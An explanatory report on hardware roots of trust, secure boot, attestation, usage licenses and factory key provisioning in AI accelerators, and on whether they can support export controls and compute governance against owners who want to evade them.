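# Hardware Roots of Trust and Secure Boot in AI Accelerators as a Basis for Governance

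## What a hardware root of trust is and why regulators want to use one

A hardware root of trust is the hardware and permanent code in a chip that every later security check relies on and that nothing else checks. Phones, servers and game consoles have had one for years. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) describes it as the first link in a chain of trust, in which each component checks the next.

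The chips that train and run large AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators, also have roots of trust. Vendors built them in to protect their products and their customers' data. More recently, policy researchers and then legislators have considered using the same parts to let a government check remotely where an AI chip is, what it runs and whether it should be running at all. A chip's owner, meaning whoever physically controls it, including a cloud operator, usually wants a security check to work. This use is more difficult because a regulated owner may want the check to fail while appearing to work.

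### A chip that checks a file

When an AI accelerator powers on, small control processors on the chip must set up its memory, power supply and links to other chips before it can compute anything useful. These processors run low-level software called firmware, which is normally stored in flash memory on the circuit board. Anyone with physical access to the board can rewrite that memory, so the chip needs a way to check that the firmware is the vendor's unaltered version.

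A hardware root of trust relies partly on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. In practice, nobody can find two files with the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes that are 256 bits long. In hexadecimal, its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A hash identifies a file exactly, but it doesn't show who made the file, because anybody can compute one.

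To sign a file, the vendor needs a key pair, which is two numbers generated together. The vendor keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to everyone. It computes a signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature matches the file. Producing a signature that passes this check requires the private key.

Take a firmware file F, and write H(F) for its hash.

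1. At the factory, the vendor stores its public key (often just the key's hash) in the chip's eFuses, on-chip bits designed to be set once and never reset.
2. When the firmware is ready, the vendor signs H(F) with its private key and ships F with the signature attached.
3. At power-on the chip runs its boot ROM, the first code it executes, which the manufacturer fixed in the silicon. This code reads F and the signature from flash, computes H(F) afresh and tests the signature against the stored public key.
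4. If the test passes, the boot ROM starts F. If it fails, the chip halts.

If an owner changes one byte of F, its hash changes and the old signature no longer matches. Making a new signature requires the vendor's private key. Substituting another public key doesn't help, because the genuine one is in the fuses. The root of trust in this example is the boot ROM, the fused key and the circuits that read them. If the boot ROM's checking code has a mistake, no later step will catch it, and every chip of that design will have it too. Security engineers call it a class break when a single flaw defeats every chip of a design.

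A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party or device. Suppose chip 4711 has its own key pair. The private key, called the device identity key, is unique to that chip and is used to prove which chip is answering. The vendor signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to chip 4711. Anyone who trusts the vendor's public key can then accept signatures from chip 4711 without having dealt with it before.

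### Blocking bad firmware and recording it

The four steps above are secure boot, a start-up process that refuses firmware without a valid signature. Measured boot is a start-up process that records a hash of each piece of firmware it loads. It makes no judgment about the firmware. In the usual scheme the chip keeps a register R that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only fold a new hash into it:

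R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(F))

where ‖ means joining the two numbers end to end. Firmware that has already started can add to the record, but it can't find an input that brings R back to the value an honest start would have left.

A chip with secure boot halts when given the altered file. A chip with only measured boot starts and runs the altered firmware normally, and the only trace is a different number in R, which goes unnoticed until someone checks it.

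In attestation, the chip produces a signed report of its identity and measured state, and another party, the verifier, checks it. The verifier first sends a fresh random number so that the owner cannot replay an old report. The chip signs its measured state together with that number, using its device identity key. The verifier then compares the measured state with its reference values, the published hashes it expects to find.

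| Firmware in the flash memory | Secure boot alone | Measured boot with attestation, no secure boot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current and signed | Runs | Runs; the report matches the current reference value |
| Altered by the owner | Chip halts | Runs; the report matches no reference value |
| Old, signed, with a known flaw | Runs | Runs; the report matches an outdated version |

The last row is a gap in plain secure boot, because an old signature stays valid forever. Chips close this gap with an anti-rollback counter, which can only increase and which sets the oldest firmware version a chip accepts.

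Secure boot restrains the chip's owner but sends no evidence to anyone else. Attestation supplies that evidence, and the recipient decides how to act on it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) summarizes an attestation architecture from the IETF, the internet's standards body, which separates the attester (here the chip) from the verifier and from the relying party, who acts on the verifier's result. A regulator could be the verifier or the relying party. If it is only the relying party and the chip's vendor does the verifying, the regulator is trusting the vendor's servers as well as its chips.

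### What vendors and their customers wanted

Companies first used hardware roots of trust for commercial purposes rather than governance. A chip vendor wants buyers to be able to tell its chips from counterfeits. It also wants to keep out malicious firmware, which sits below the operating system and can survive a full reinstall of the software above it. NVIDIA says the purpose of GPU attestation is to prove that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. Other industries adopted such mechanisms earlier. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists several examples. Apple uses them to keep unauthorized applications off iPhones, Google to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and game companies to catch cheats.

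Someone who rents a cloud GPU sends code, data and perhaps a very expensive model through a host machine that another company runs, and that host could read all of it. Newer GPUs therefore have an optional confidential-computing mode that shields the customer's code and data from the host. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that dedicated circuits on Nvidia's H100 encrypt the traffic between GPU and host. The customer first asks for an attestation report and sends the data only if the report is good.

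The feature looks promising to a regulator because it already serves cloud customers who distrust the chip's owner to some degree. But a customer who gets a bad report can withhold their data and lose only a few minutes. A regulator who gets a bad report, or no report, about a chip in another country has no such easy remedy.

### Why policy researchers took them up

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and tightened the rules a year later. The rules have been hard to enforce because, as CNAS pointed out, officials have no reliable way to learn who holds a chip after export. A smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, but exposing it can take years. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors,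 and then shipped them to China.

Rules about AI training have a similar problem. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the EU, US and British approaches and found that all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

When the Commerce Department tightened its rules in October 2023, it also invited proposals for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large AI models, and suggested that chips with such features could be exempt from the controls. Two reports on the subject came out within ten days of each other in January 2024.

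The first, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module checks that the chip has valid, up-to-date firmware and software and, where the rules require one, a current operating license. If either is missing, it blocks the chip from operating. Secure boot as the industry ordinarily uses it will start an acceptable signed version indefinitely. The CNAS design goes further by making firmware and licenses expire, partly to protect the mechanism itself, since owners would have to install the fix when someone finds a vulnerability in the firmware.

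CNAS argued that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the needed features. It acknowledged that commercial versions typically do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and estimated that hardening them would take 18 months to four years. It proposed three stages: first firmware updates with a simple license check, then chips that show visible traces of tampering, then chips that resist it. Somebody would also have to track who owns the chips and inspect them where needed, so the system could not be purely remote.

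The second report came from the research organization RAND, where Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues introduced the term "hardware-enabled governance mechanisms". Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, outlines two mechanisms for limiting the use of US-designed chips and an analysis of attacks on them. According to Ansari, one is a "Fixed Set", in which a chip communicates at high bandwidth only with a preauthorized group of other chips, making it hard to assemble a large training cluster. The other is "Offline Licensing", under which a GPU drops to 1% of its computing performance when its license expires. RAND compared it to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for a fee. The RAND researchers pointed to features the H100 already had as a foundation, namely keys fused into the chip at manufacture,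 secure boot and attestation.

struct (2024), a technical blog, remarked that the two papers propose much the same thing and that it closely resembles digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films they have paid for. The comparison is fair as far as the design goes. In both cases a device in the user's hands enforces someone else's rule against the user.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives the clearest example of how little new technology a license needs, with a design that could be delivered as a firmware update. The license is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains a chip's ID, a serial number and a usage allowance. Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 clock cycles, or about six to eight days at 1.5 to 2 gigahertz. The firmware checks the signature, confirms that the license is for this chip and that its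 serial number is higher than any used before, records the number in protected memory and starts counting down. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts until it receives another license.

In this design, the firmware file contains the regulator's public key, and the vendor's signature on that file keeps the owner from replacing the key. Anyone who can sign firmware as the vendor can therefore remove the license check, so Petrie treats the vendor's signing key as something to guard as closely as the regulator's own.

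Later proposals are more ambitious. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" that could enforce or verify many rules, perhaps by extending the open-source root-of-trust designs OpenTitan and Caliptra. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering for the annual defense bill in late 2026, is narrower and aims to detect smuggled chips. The House committee text of March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigned for the bill, quoted a clause stating that it may not be construed as requiring a kill switch or geofencing.

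Industry has been inconsistent about whether chip tracking can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled that Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions, though not in writing, that of course they could do it.

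### Five claims about a chip

A regulator-facing guarantee is a claim about a chip that an outside authority can rely on even if the chip's owner wants it to be false. The proposals above can be reduced to five such claims, and current chips support some of them far better than others.

1. This is a genuine, known chip. The evidence is a signature from the device identity key and a vendor's certificate for that key. "Known" also takes a register that links each chip to a buyer.
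2. It runs approved firmware. Secure boot enforces this and attestation reports it. At present the party that approves is the vendor.
3. It is in a stated place. A server at a known location sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it and replies. No signal outruns light, so a reply within one millisecond puts the signer less than 150 kilometers away. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, judged this the most robust remote method, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but wanted physical inspections alongside it and warned that its shortcomings had received too little attention.
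4. It stops without a license. This is the CNAS module and RAND's Offline Licensing.
5. It ran only permitted workloads. The modest form is a signed count of the operations performed, to compare with a legal threshold. The demanding form, which O'Gara and colleagues call detailed workload verification, would show which data went into a model or which safety tests a developer ran, without exposing the model.

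*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the export-control problem into where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. The third and fifth claims on the list cover location and purpose, but none covers the user, because a chip cannot identify who is paying to use it. Identifying the user will still require customer checks and paperwork, even as chips improve.

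The third, fourth and fifth claims also depend on the first two, so they are no stronger than those two. A location check measures the distance to whatever holds the device identity key, so if an owner extracted the key from the chip, the regulator would be locating some other computer. In Petrie's design, firmware does the counting for a license, so a chip that accepts altered firmware can stop counting. A signed count of operations is vulnerable to both key extraction and altered firmware.

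## Deciding whom the chip must resist

Whether a chip is secure depends on who is attacking it and what they want. Security engineers describe this in a threat model, which *Hardware Platform Security for Mobile Devices* (2022) describes as an account of the adversary's capabilities and the assets that need protection. A software adversary can interfere with programs on a device, while a hardware adversary can access the components directly. One device can have several threat models, because its maker, owner and users want to protect different things from different people. A regulator who relies on a chip's existing security features also relies on the threat model behind them, which the vendor wrote with other customers in mind.

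### When the owner is the attacker

Most security features on a personal device protect its owner. Secure boot on a laptop, for example, keeps out malware that the owner doesn't want. In cloud confidential computing, the chip protects a tenant's data even from the company that owns the machine. But that company sells the protection, so it has good commercial reasons to turn the feature on, install updates and keep strangers away from the servers.

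When a chip reports to an authority that can fine its owner or stop the hardware, the owner can gain from making it report falsely, and others in the building may have no reason to object. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone trying to get around an on-chip mechanism, so the term covers a company that wants to avoid a rule as well as a hostile state.

Other industries have dealt with customers who tamper with their products for decades. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, observes that many users of tamper-resistant chips have business models that "make their customers the enemy". Printer makers, for example, want to stop people from using cheaper ink. The customer owns the product and has a strong incentive to tamper with it.

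Anderson's history of the smartcard shows how much that incentive matters. Until about 1995, the companies that bought smartcards would not pay for serious security. This did little harm while the cards were phone SIMs, because someone who hacked their own SIM could only charge calls to their own account. Then, in 1993, satellite broadcasters encrypted *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had been picking up from British broadcasts for years. Nobody in Germany could buy it legally at any price. Many keen computer science students started looking for flaws in the cards, and pirates openly sold forgeries in countries that had not yet outlawed them. So if a chip's users have had nothing to gain from attacking it, its good security record is weak evidence of how it will fare once they do.

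### What Nvidia's threat model covers

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the threat model for Nvidia's confidential-computing mode. The three main goals are to stop the host machine from reading a tenant's code and data, to stop it from altering them, and to prevent leaks through a device inserted into the wiring between components. The model covers software attacks, "basic physical attacks" such as that inserted device, rollback to older software, attacks on the cryptography, and the replay of old data. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service.

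The H100's confidential mode already assumes a fairly hostile setting. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines the mode from outside and lists what a malicious host may try: rewriting the GPU's firmware, reassigning the GPU to another tenant, tampering with traffic on the link, or pulling the card out of its slot. The tenant's data should stay safe throughout. Real systems don't always achieve this. In 2025, for instance, the TEE.fail attack defeated memory protection on some server processors. Still, a regulator can reuse much of this design, starting with the refusal to run unsigned firmware.

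The difficulty is that the mode can protect the company being regulated. In a public cloud, the host and the tenant are different parties, but a company that trains its own models on its own GPUs is both. The design trusts the tenant's virtual machine, which, as Gu and colleagues note, has full privileges to configure the GPU. The owner is therefore on the trusted side, and the mode hides the owner's work from everyone else, including the regulator.

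Performance counters illustrate this conflict. Nvidia disables access to them in full confidential mode because their readings could reveal what a tenant is running. Yet according to Ansari, RAND's researchers suggested that a regulator could adapt the H100's existing counters to measure computation. To serve both purposes, a chip would need to release a trustworthy total without the detailed readings that could expose a tenant's workload.

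### What the exclusions cost a regulator

A sophisticated physical attack might involve opening the chip's package to probe the wiring inside. Gu and colleagues explain that modern multilayer packaging makes this difficult and that an attempt is likely to destroy the silicon. That is a reasonable ground for leaving such attacks out of a cloud tenant's threat model, because an attacker who destroys the chip also loses the data they want. The data is on that particular chip only for the length of a job, and the chip discards the encryption keys when the job ends or the GPU resets.

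An owner who wants to defeat a regulator is in a better position, because no particular chip has to survive. The owner wants something that remains useful after the chip is ruined, such as a device identity key or knowledge of a design flaw. A company with 10,000 GPUs could ruin twenty of them and treat the loss as a research expense. RAND's report, which Ansari quotes, says that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". If physical attacks are a realistic danger, a regulator needs protection for the key and the circuits beyond what Nvidia promises.

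Denial of service affects a regulator differently from a tenant. The white paper's examples are a host that removes a tenant's network access and one that disconnects the GPU's power. The tenant can complain and switch to another host. A regulator who expects a daily report from a chip and receives nothing can't tell whether the chip is broken, in storage or training a model on an isolated network.

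Some pay-TV companies ran into the same problem. They gave each new subscriber a card that opened every channel, and later sent messages to cancel the channels the subscriber hadn't paid for. Anderson recounts that people found ways to block the messages and kept watching.

The usual remedy is to make the chip stop working unless it keeps receiving authorization. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes this because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place. In its design, thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each enables essential circuits only if it has recently received authorization. A block generates a fresh random number, which the owner would probably pass on to the authorizer, and the authorizer returns a license valid only for that number. The owner can still fail to deliver messages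 in either direction, but the chip then stops when its authorization runs out.

This shifts the harm of a failure onto honest owners, who may lose computing time if their network connection or their regulator's server breaks. Longer licenses reduce that risk but also let a smuggled chip run longer before it stops.

### Time, power and the choice to do nothing

A cloud job may last hours or weeks, but a chip can stay with its owner for years while attacks improve. In 2001, Anderson advised on the design of a chip with countermeasures against the attacks its designers knew about. By 2009, his colleague Sergei Skorobogatov had extracted a key from it by a method they had not anticipated, using a light sensor sold to amateur astronomers. An AI chip exported in 2026 may similarly have to withstand the attacks of the early 2030s, and its vendor will be able to replace its firmware but not its silicon.

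The owner also controls the power supply, and so decides when the chip starts, stops and resets. Some early payphone cards relied on the card reader for the voltage needed to update their memory. Users could withhold that voltage to stop the card from recording the credit they had spent. The same problem applies to a licensed AI chip that counts down a usage allowance, since the count must survive a power cut at any moment the owner chooses.

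Confidential-computing mode is optional and somebody has to enable it, so an owner can avoid its restrictions without attacking the chip, by leaving the mode off and using the GPU normally. Gu and colleagues report that the setting can be stored in a memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset. When the mode is off, some of Nvidia's assurances do not apply, including the white paper's statement that the mode disables a common type of debug port.

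Updates raise a similar problem. Rollback protection stops an owner from returning to an older firmware version, but it doesn't make anyone install a newer one. When a vendor fixes a flaw, a cloud provider's customers expect it to install the fix, but a regulated owner who knows how to exploit the flaw has a reason not to. The expiring firmware in the CNAS proposal would take that choice away.

### How capable an attacker to plan for

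In 1991, IBM proposed classifying attackers as clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders, or funded organizations with teams of specialists, and engineers used this classification for years. Anderson considers it somewhat dated, because outsiders can now rent equipment that only the specialists used to have. A machine that cuts and rewires individual circuits on a chip rents for about a hundred dollars an hour.

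Ansari offers a newer scheme for AI hardware, with three tiers.

- **Commercial actors** want to avoid license fees or reporting duties. They mostly look for weaknesses in logic, such as poorly enforced secure boot or a mistake in the code that checks licenses. Properly implemented roots of trust and signed firmware can, in principle, deal with them.
- **Well-resourced non-state actors** in permissive jurisdictions can also attack selected chips physically. They might measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to infer a key, or disturb its voltage so that a license check goes wrong.
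- **Nation-states** have semiconductor laboratories that can open a chip, edit its circuits or reconstruct the whole design. They may also be able to plant a backdoor during design, manufacture or packaging, which would then be present in an entire production run.

Some of the proposals may not resist even the second tier of attackers. Petrie's security blocks have about 40,000 transistors each, and Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for the defenses that smartcards and payment terminals need against such attacks. A single hardened enclosure can concentrate defenses in one place, but it is also a single point of failure.

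The tiers describe what an attacker can do. CNAS also distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A covert cheat has to appear compliant, so the risk of discovery is a deterrent. An owner who has already broken openly with the regulator doesn't care whether tampering leaves marks on a chip. Resisting two governments with equally good laboratories could therefore require quite different hardware, depending on whether each still admits inspectors.

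### What an attack costs per chip

Ansari argues that even a nation-state could not plausibly open and alter chips one by one in the thousands. The argument depends on how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. Suppose an attack costs F dollars to develop and then v dollars to apply to each chip. For n chips, the average cost is

cost per chip = F/n + v

As an illustration, a class break might cost $1 million to find and $50 per chip to apply, while a physical attack might cost $20,000 per chip, excluding development costs.

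| Chips attacked | Class break, per chip | Physical attack, per chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $100,050 | $20,000 |
| 100 | $10,050 | $20,000 |
| 10,000 | $150 | $20,000 |
| 100,000 | $60 | $20,000 |

The class break is cheaper than the physical attack from 51 chips upward. For 10,000 chips, it costs $1.5 million in total, against $200 million for the physical attack. If evading the rule is worth $5,000 per chip to the owner, the physical attack always loses money, while the class break is profitable from 203 chips upward. Whoever finds the flaw can also sell or publish it, and later users may then pay little more than the $50 per chip.

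Pay-TV and bank cards show the same difference in practice. Pay-TV cards often shared one secret key, so a single break could let a pirate sell hundreds of thousands of clones, whereas breaking a bank card exposes one account. Anderson concludes that for products that go online at least occasionally, the main problem is stopping attacks from scaling. For an AI chip, this favors a different secret in every chip and a way to force repairs quickly, so that an attacker has to spend the million dollars again.

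The example also qualifies Ansari's argument in two ways. First, a government might well pay $200 million to free 10,000 advanced chips from control, although finding enough skilled people and machines could be harder than finding the money. Second, the two kinds of attack can overlap. An attacker might take a few chips apart to find a flaw that works on all the others through software. The physical work would then be part of the $1 million, and its slowness and destructiveness would offer little protection.

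All such figures are guesses until somebody tries to break the chips' security. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of today's AI chips, which would give regulators some evidence of F's value.

### Evidence of tampering instead of proof against it

Ansari concludes that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. For the two lower tiers, breaking it should cost more than complying. For nation-states, an attack should leave detectable evidence. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check governments' declarations about their nuclear material but can't physically prevent misuse. CNAS likewise thought tamper-evident chips could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible.

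Sampling statistics support this argument. If an owner has altered 500 of 10,000 chips, an inspector who examines 100 at random has about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of missing every altered one. If the owner has altered only 100, that chance rises to about 37%. Small-scale cheating may therefore go unnoticed, but an owner who needs thousands of altered chips for a large training run would almost certainly be caught.

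Complete tamper-proofing is not yet possible. O'Gara and colleagues list robust protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. Strong defenses can also be triggered by accident. Some security modules erase their secrets when they get too cold, because freezing is one way to attack them, but the hold of a cargo plane can reach −40°C. Anderson's group bought modules online that no longer worked when they arrived. A false alarm that disabled an accelerator would be much more expensive.

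But tamper evidence works only if the inspector sees all the chips and can recognize the signs. Anderson describes banks that posted a guard to watch the engineer who serviced their security modules, though the guard could hardly judge what the engineer was doing. Ansari acknowledges that chips are harder to track than nuclear material because they emit no radiation for border detectors to pick up. If an owner has moved half the chips elsewhere, an inspector could check the rest perfectly and not learn that any were missing, unless there is a reliable register to count against.

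The more serious gap in tamper evidence is the class break. An attack through firmware leaves the package untouched, so a physical seal can't reveal the cheapest attack in the example above. Inspectors would have to read the firmware with their own equipment, since an attacker who has broken a chip's root of trust can make it report anything. A backdoor from the factory is worse still, because every chip in the batch would look the same and an inspector would need a trusted design to compare it with. Tamper evidence is a sensible standard for physical attacks on individual chips, but a regulator still needs permanent boot code and signature checks without exploitable mistakes.

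*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, argues that many failures of trusted execution environments (TEEs) happened because buyers never demanded high security. TEEs are hardware that isolates code and data, as Nvidia's confidential mode does. Intel's SGX, for example, once protected memory against replay, but Intel dropped this protection because it slowed the processor down. If this is right, governments could create the missing demand by requiring stronger chips. That would improve future hardware but not the chips that owners already have.

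### Ways around a chip that holds

Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, has raised concerns that would apply even if the hardware resisted every attack. In a 2024 study, he, Girish Sastry and others called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". According to Ansari, they also noted that each year developers can reach a given level of AI performance with less, cheaper and more decentralized computing power. An owner deciding whether to spend $150 or $20,000 on breaking a chip therefore has alternatives, such as unregulated chips or a more efficient training method, and hardening the chip does not make these more expensive.

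Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield have also warned that intrusive governance of computing power could infringe civil liberties, and that centralizing control over it could entrench existing inequalities of power. The people who hold the controls are thus another possible adversary, one that Ansari's tiers leave out. A chip's owner has reason to fear a government that withholds licenses for political ends, or an official who uses a compliance report to learn trade secrets. One proposal that Ansari describes would share the power to license by requiring all, or a majority, of a defined set of governments to approve each license. Requiring approval from all of them would let any one government shut the chips down by refusing, which a majority rule, such as three out of five, would prevent.

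## Giving each chip an identity at the factory

When a GPU die comes off the production line, it has the same circuits as every other die of its design and nothing to prove which one it is. The factory then gives it a secret and a certificate, a process called provisioning. If someone copies the secret at this stage, they can later use any computer to impersonate that chip with valid signatures.

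### From blank die to registered chip

Provisioning usually follows this order, though some makers write the certificate to the chip before the final lock and others keep it elsewhere.

1. The chip or an outside machine creates a secret, a large random number from which the chip can compute its device identity key.
2. The factory binds the secret to one die, usually by writing it into eFuses.
3. The chip computes the matching public key and sends it out with its serial number.
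4. A certificate authority, a party whose signatures others have agreed to trust, signs a certificate for the public key.
5. The vendor enters the chip in a registry.
6. The factory locks the circuits that could read or rewrite the secret.

Many chip companies pay an outside firm to test and package their chips. Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), who work at Intel, describe how such a firm can handle the middle steps. It reads the public key from the silicon during early testing, puts it in a signed file with the die's identifier and sends the file to a separate certificate facility. It later writes the certificate to the chip and physically disables access to the storage that holds it. Neither the file nor the certificate contains a secret, so the firm can handle both without learning the private key. The danger is in how the private key is created and stored.

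Factories test chips through debug connections that can reach deep into the hardware, so anyone with a debug cable might be able to read a secret written before the tests. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* sets out the steps for Caliptra, the open-source root-of-trust design. Fuses record the chip's life-cycle stage, and the chip can't return to an earlier one. The factory tests the die, moves it to a manufacturing stage, and only then writes the secret into fuses and locks them. The chip next produces a certificate request with an authentication code. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine that holds signing keys, checks the code before it signs.

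The guide is advisory, so a maker can ignore it and still use the Caliptra name. It also doesn't cover how to secure the factory's systems. A regulator who knows that a chip contains Caliptra can therefore infer a good deal about its design, but very little about who handled the secret.

Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) describes in unusual detail how Titan, the small security chip in Google's servers, gets its identity at the factory. New chips enter a secure room at a contractor's plant through an opening in the wall. Four cameras monitor the room, and nobody is inside while the machines work. Each new chip connects to another Titan, called a Scribe, which sends it the provisioning software. The new chip checks the software's signature, generates a random secret and burns it into its own fuses. The Scribe receives only the public key, which it signs and uploads to Google's registry.

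Google also planned for the theft of a Scribe. The Scribe keeps its signing key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so it must fetch the key again from a Google service at every start. Registering a new Scribe requires an in-person ceremony and the agreement of several people. This is Google's own account, so a regulator would still want an outsider to confirm it, but it shows that a vendor can describe its process in this much detail without helping a thief.

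### Keys made outside the chip

The simplest way to give a chip a key is to generate the key on another machine and inject it into the chip. Chowdhury and colleagues consider this method cheap and flexible, and they mention a dedicated Intel facility that generates keys in advance. The method also avoids relying on an untested random number generator inside a new die.

The drawback is that the key exists outside the chip before it is injected, so staff at the generating facility could copy it, as could anyone who intercepts the delivery or controls the injecting machine. The factory may delete its copy afterward, but nobody can prove this by examining the chip. The injected key is usually stored in fuses, so it ages and can leak from the silicon in the same ways as a key that the chip generated itself. Failed dies are also a nuisance, because each leaves behind a usable key without a working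 chip.

Estonia found out how hard it is to detect that a chip's keys were generated outside it. The country's national identity card has a chip that holds private keys, which people use to sign legal documents and vote online. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains that the rules required the card to generate its own keys and never release them. But Parsovs's *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* described several flaws in the manufacturing process, which he had found by studying certificates in a public repository. According to the newspaper Postimees, researchers eventually confirmed that the keys of 74,581 cards had been generated outside the chip. That took nearly 18 months, because the state agency in charge did not take Parsovs at his word. Nobody reported any misuse of the keys.

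Parsovs could do this because software that generates RSA keys often leaves a statistical trace in the public key. Nvidia's GPUs use elliptic-curve keys, whose private half is a random number, and a good random number generator leaves no such trace. So a regulator probably couldn't repeat the Estonian discovery on GPUs by studying certificates. It would have to watch the factory to learn where the keys came from.

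### Keys made on the chip and kept in fuses

If the chip generates its own secret, as Titan does, nobody outside ever needs to have it. Someone could still copy it by substituting dishonest provisioning software, or by reading the fuses before the factory locks them. The other danger is a bad random number generator. The Estonian cards also had a problem of this kind. In 2017 Czech researchers found a flaw in the way a widely used card chip generated RSA keys. Estonia avoided replacing the cards by updating them to elliptic-curve keys, which the chip also supported. A GPU whose only identity is a weak number in its fuses could not be updated this way, and the weakness would be a class break.

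A fuse is a tiny conductor that the factory changes permanently with a burst of current. The change remains when the power is off, so a laboratory that strips away the layers above may be able to read the bits under a microscope. Designers therefore try to ensure that reading the fuses is not enough to recover a chip's identity. CHIPS Alliance specifies that Caliptra's fuses hold the device secret in obfuscated form. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, reports that Titan draws its identity from fuses, flash, read-only memory and logic circuits, so an attacker has to defeat all of them. Combining these sources adds less protection than it seems to if some of them are the same in every chip, because an attacker has to recover those only once.

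Fuses are reliable over time, but a badly programmed one can drift and read wrongly years later, so factories read the bits back under strict conditions and often store spare copies or check bits. If a die fails this test before it receives a certificate, the vendor loses only that die and can scrap it like any other defective one.

### Keys rebuilt at every start

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that derives a secret from random manufacturing variation. A common kind uses ordinary memory cells. Each cell has two halves designed to be identical, but no two transistors come out quite the same. Because of these differences, most cells return to their own usual value, 0 or 1, nearly every time the chip powers on, and the pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip. The chip rebuilds its key from that pattern at each start, so it doesn't need to store the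 key.

A microscope cannot find a PUF key while the chip is off, because no key is stored. But the key is present in the circuits whenever the chip uses it, and a well-equipped laboratory can attack a running chip. The factory also has to measure the pattern once at the start, and an insider who could read the cells through a test port at that moment could copy it. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore go too far in calling PUF keys "unextractable".

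PUFs age worse than fuses. Years of voltage and heat change the transistors slightly, and some cells begin to settle to the opposite value. Temperature also changes the readings. The factory must reject dies whose cells are already too noisy, which reduces yield, and leave a margin for further errors in the rest. If a chip exceeds that margin after four years, it may still compute perfectly but can no longer authenticate itself. A regulator would see an honest owner's chip stop authenticating, as a smuggled one might.

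### How a noisy pattern gives an exact key

A key with a single wrong bit is useless, so the chip needs error correction. The simplest method spreads each key bit over several cells. Suppose the key bit is 1 and seven cells first read 0110100. The chip combines the key bit with each reading by exclusive-or, which gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. It stores the result, 1001011, as helper data.

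At a later startup, the third cell flips and the cells read 0100100. Combining this with the helper data gives 1101111. Six of the seven bits are 1, so the chip recovers the right bit by majority vote. It recovers the wrong bit only if four or more of the seven cells flip.

In general, if each cell flips independently with probability p and the chip uses an odd number n of cells for each bit, the chance of getting that bit wrong is

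P_bit = Σ C(n,k) p^k (1−p)^(n−k), summed from k = (n+1)/2 to n

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k cells out of n. A 256-bit key fails if any of its bits is wrong:

P_key = 1 − (1 − P_bit)^256

With a 10% error rate, the results are as follows.

| Cells per key bit | Cells in total | One bit is wrong | The key fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1,792 | 1 time in 370 | 50% of starts |
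| 15 | 3,840 | 1 time in 30,000 | 0.9% of starts |
| 33 | 8,448 | 1 time in 420 million | 1 start in 1.6 million |

Using seven cells per bit is far too unreliable for 256 bits, even though it seems ample for one. Even with fifteen cells per bit, about 86 of the GPUs in a 10,000-GPU data center would be left without an identity after a restart. Retrying helps when the errors come from temporary noise, but not when the cells have aged.

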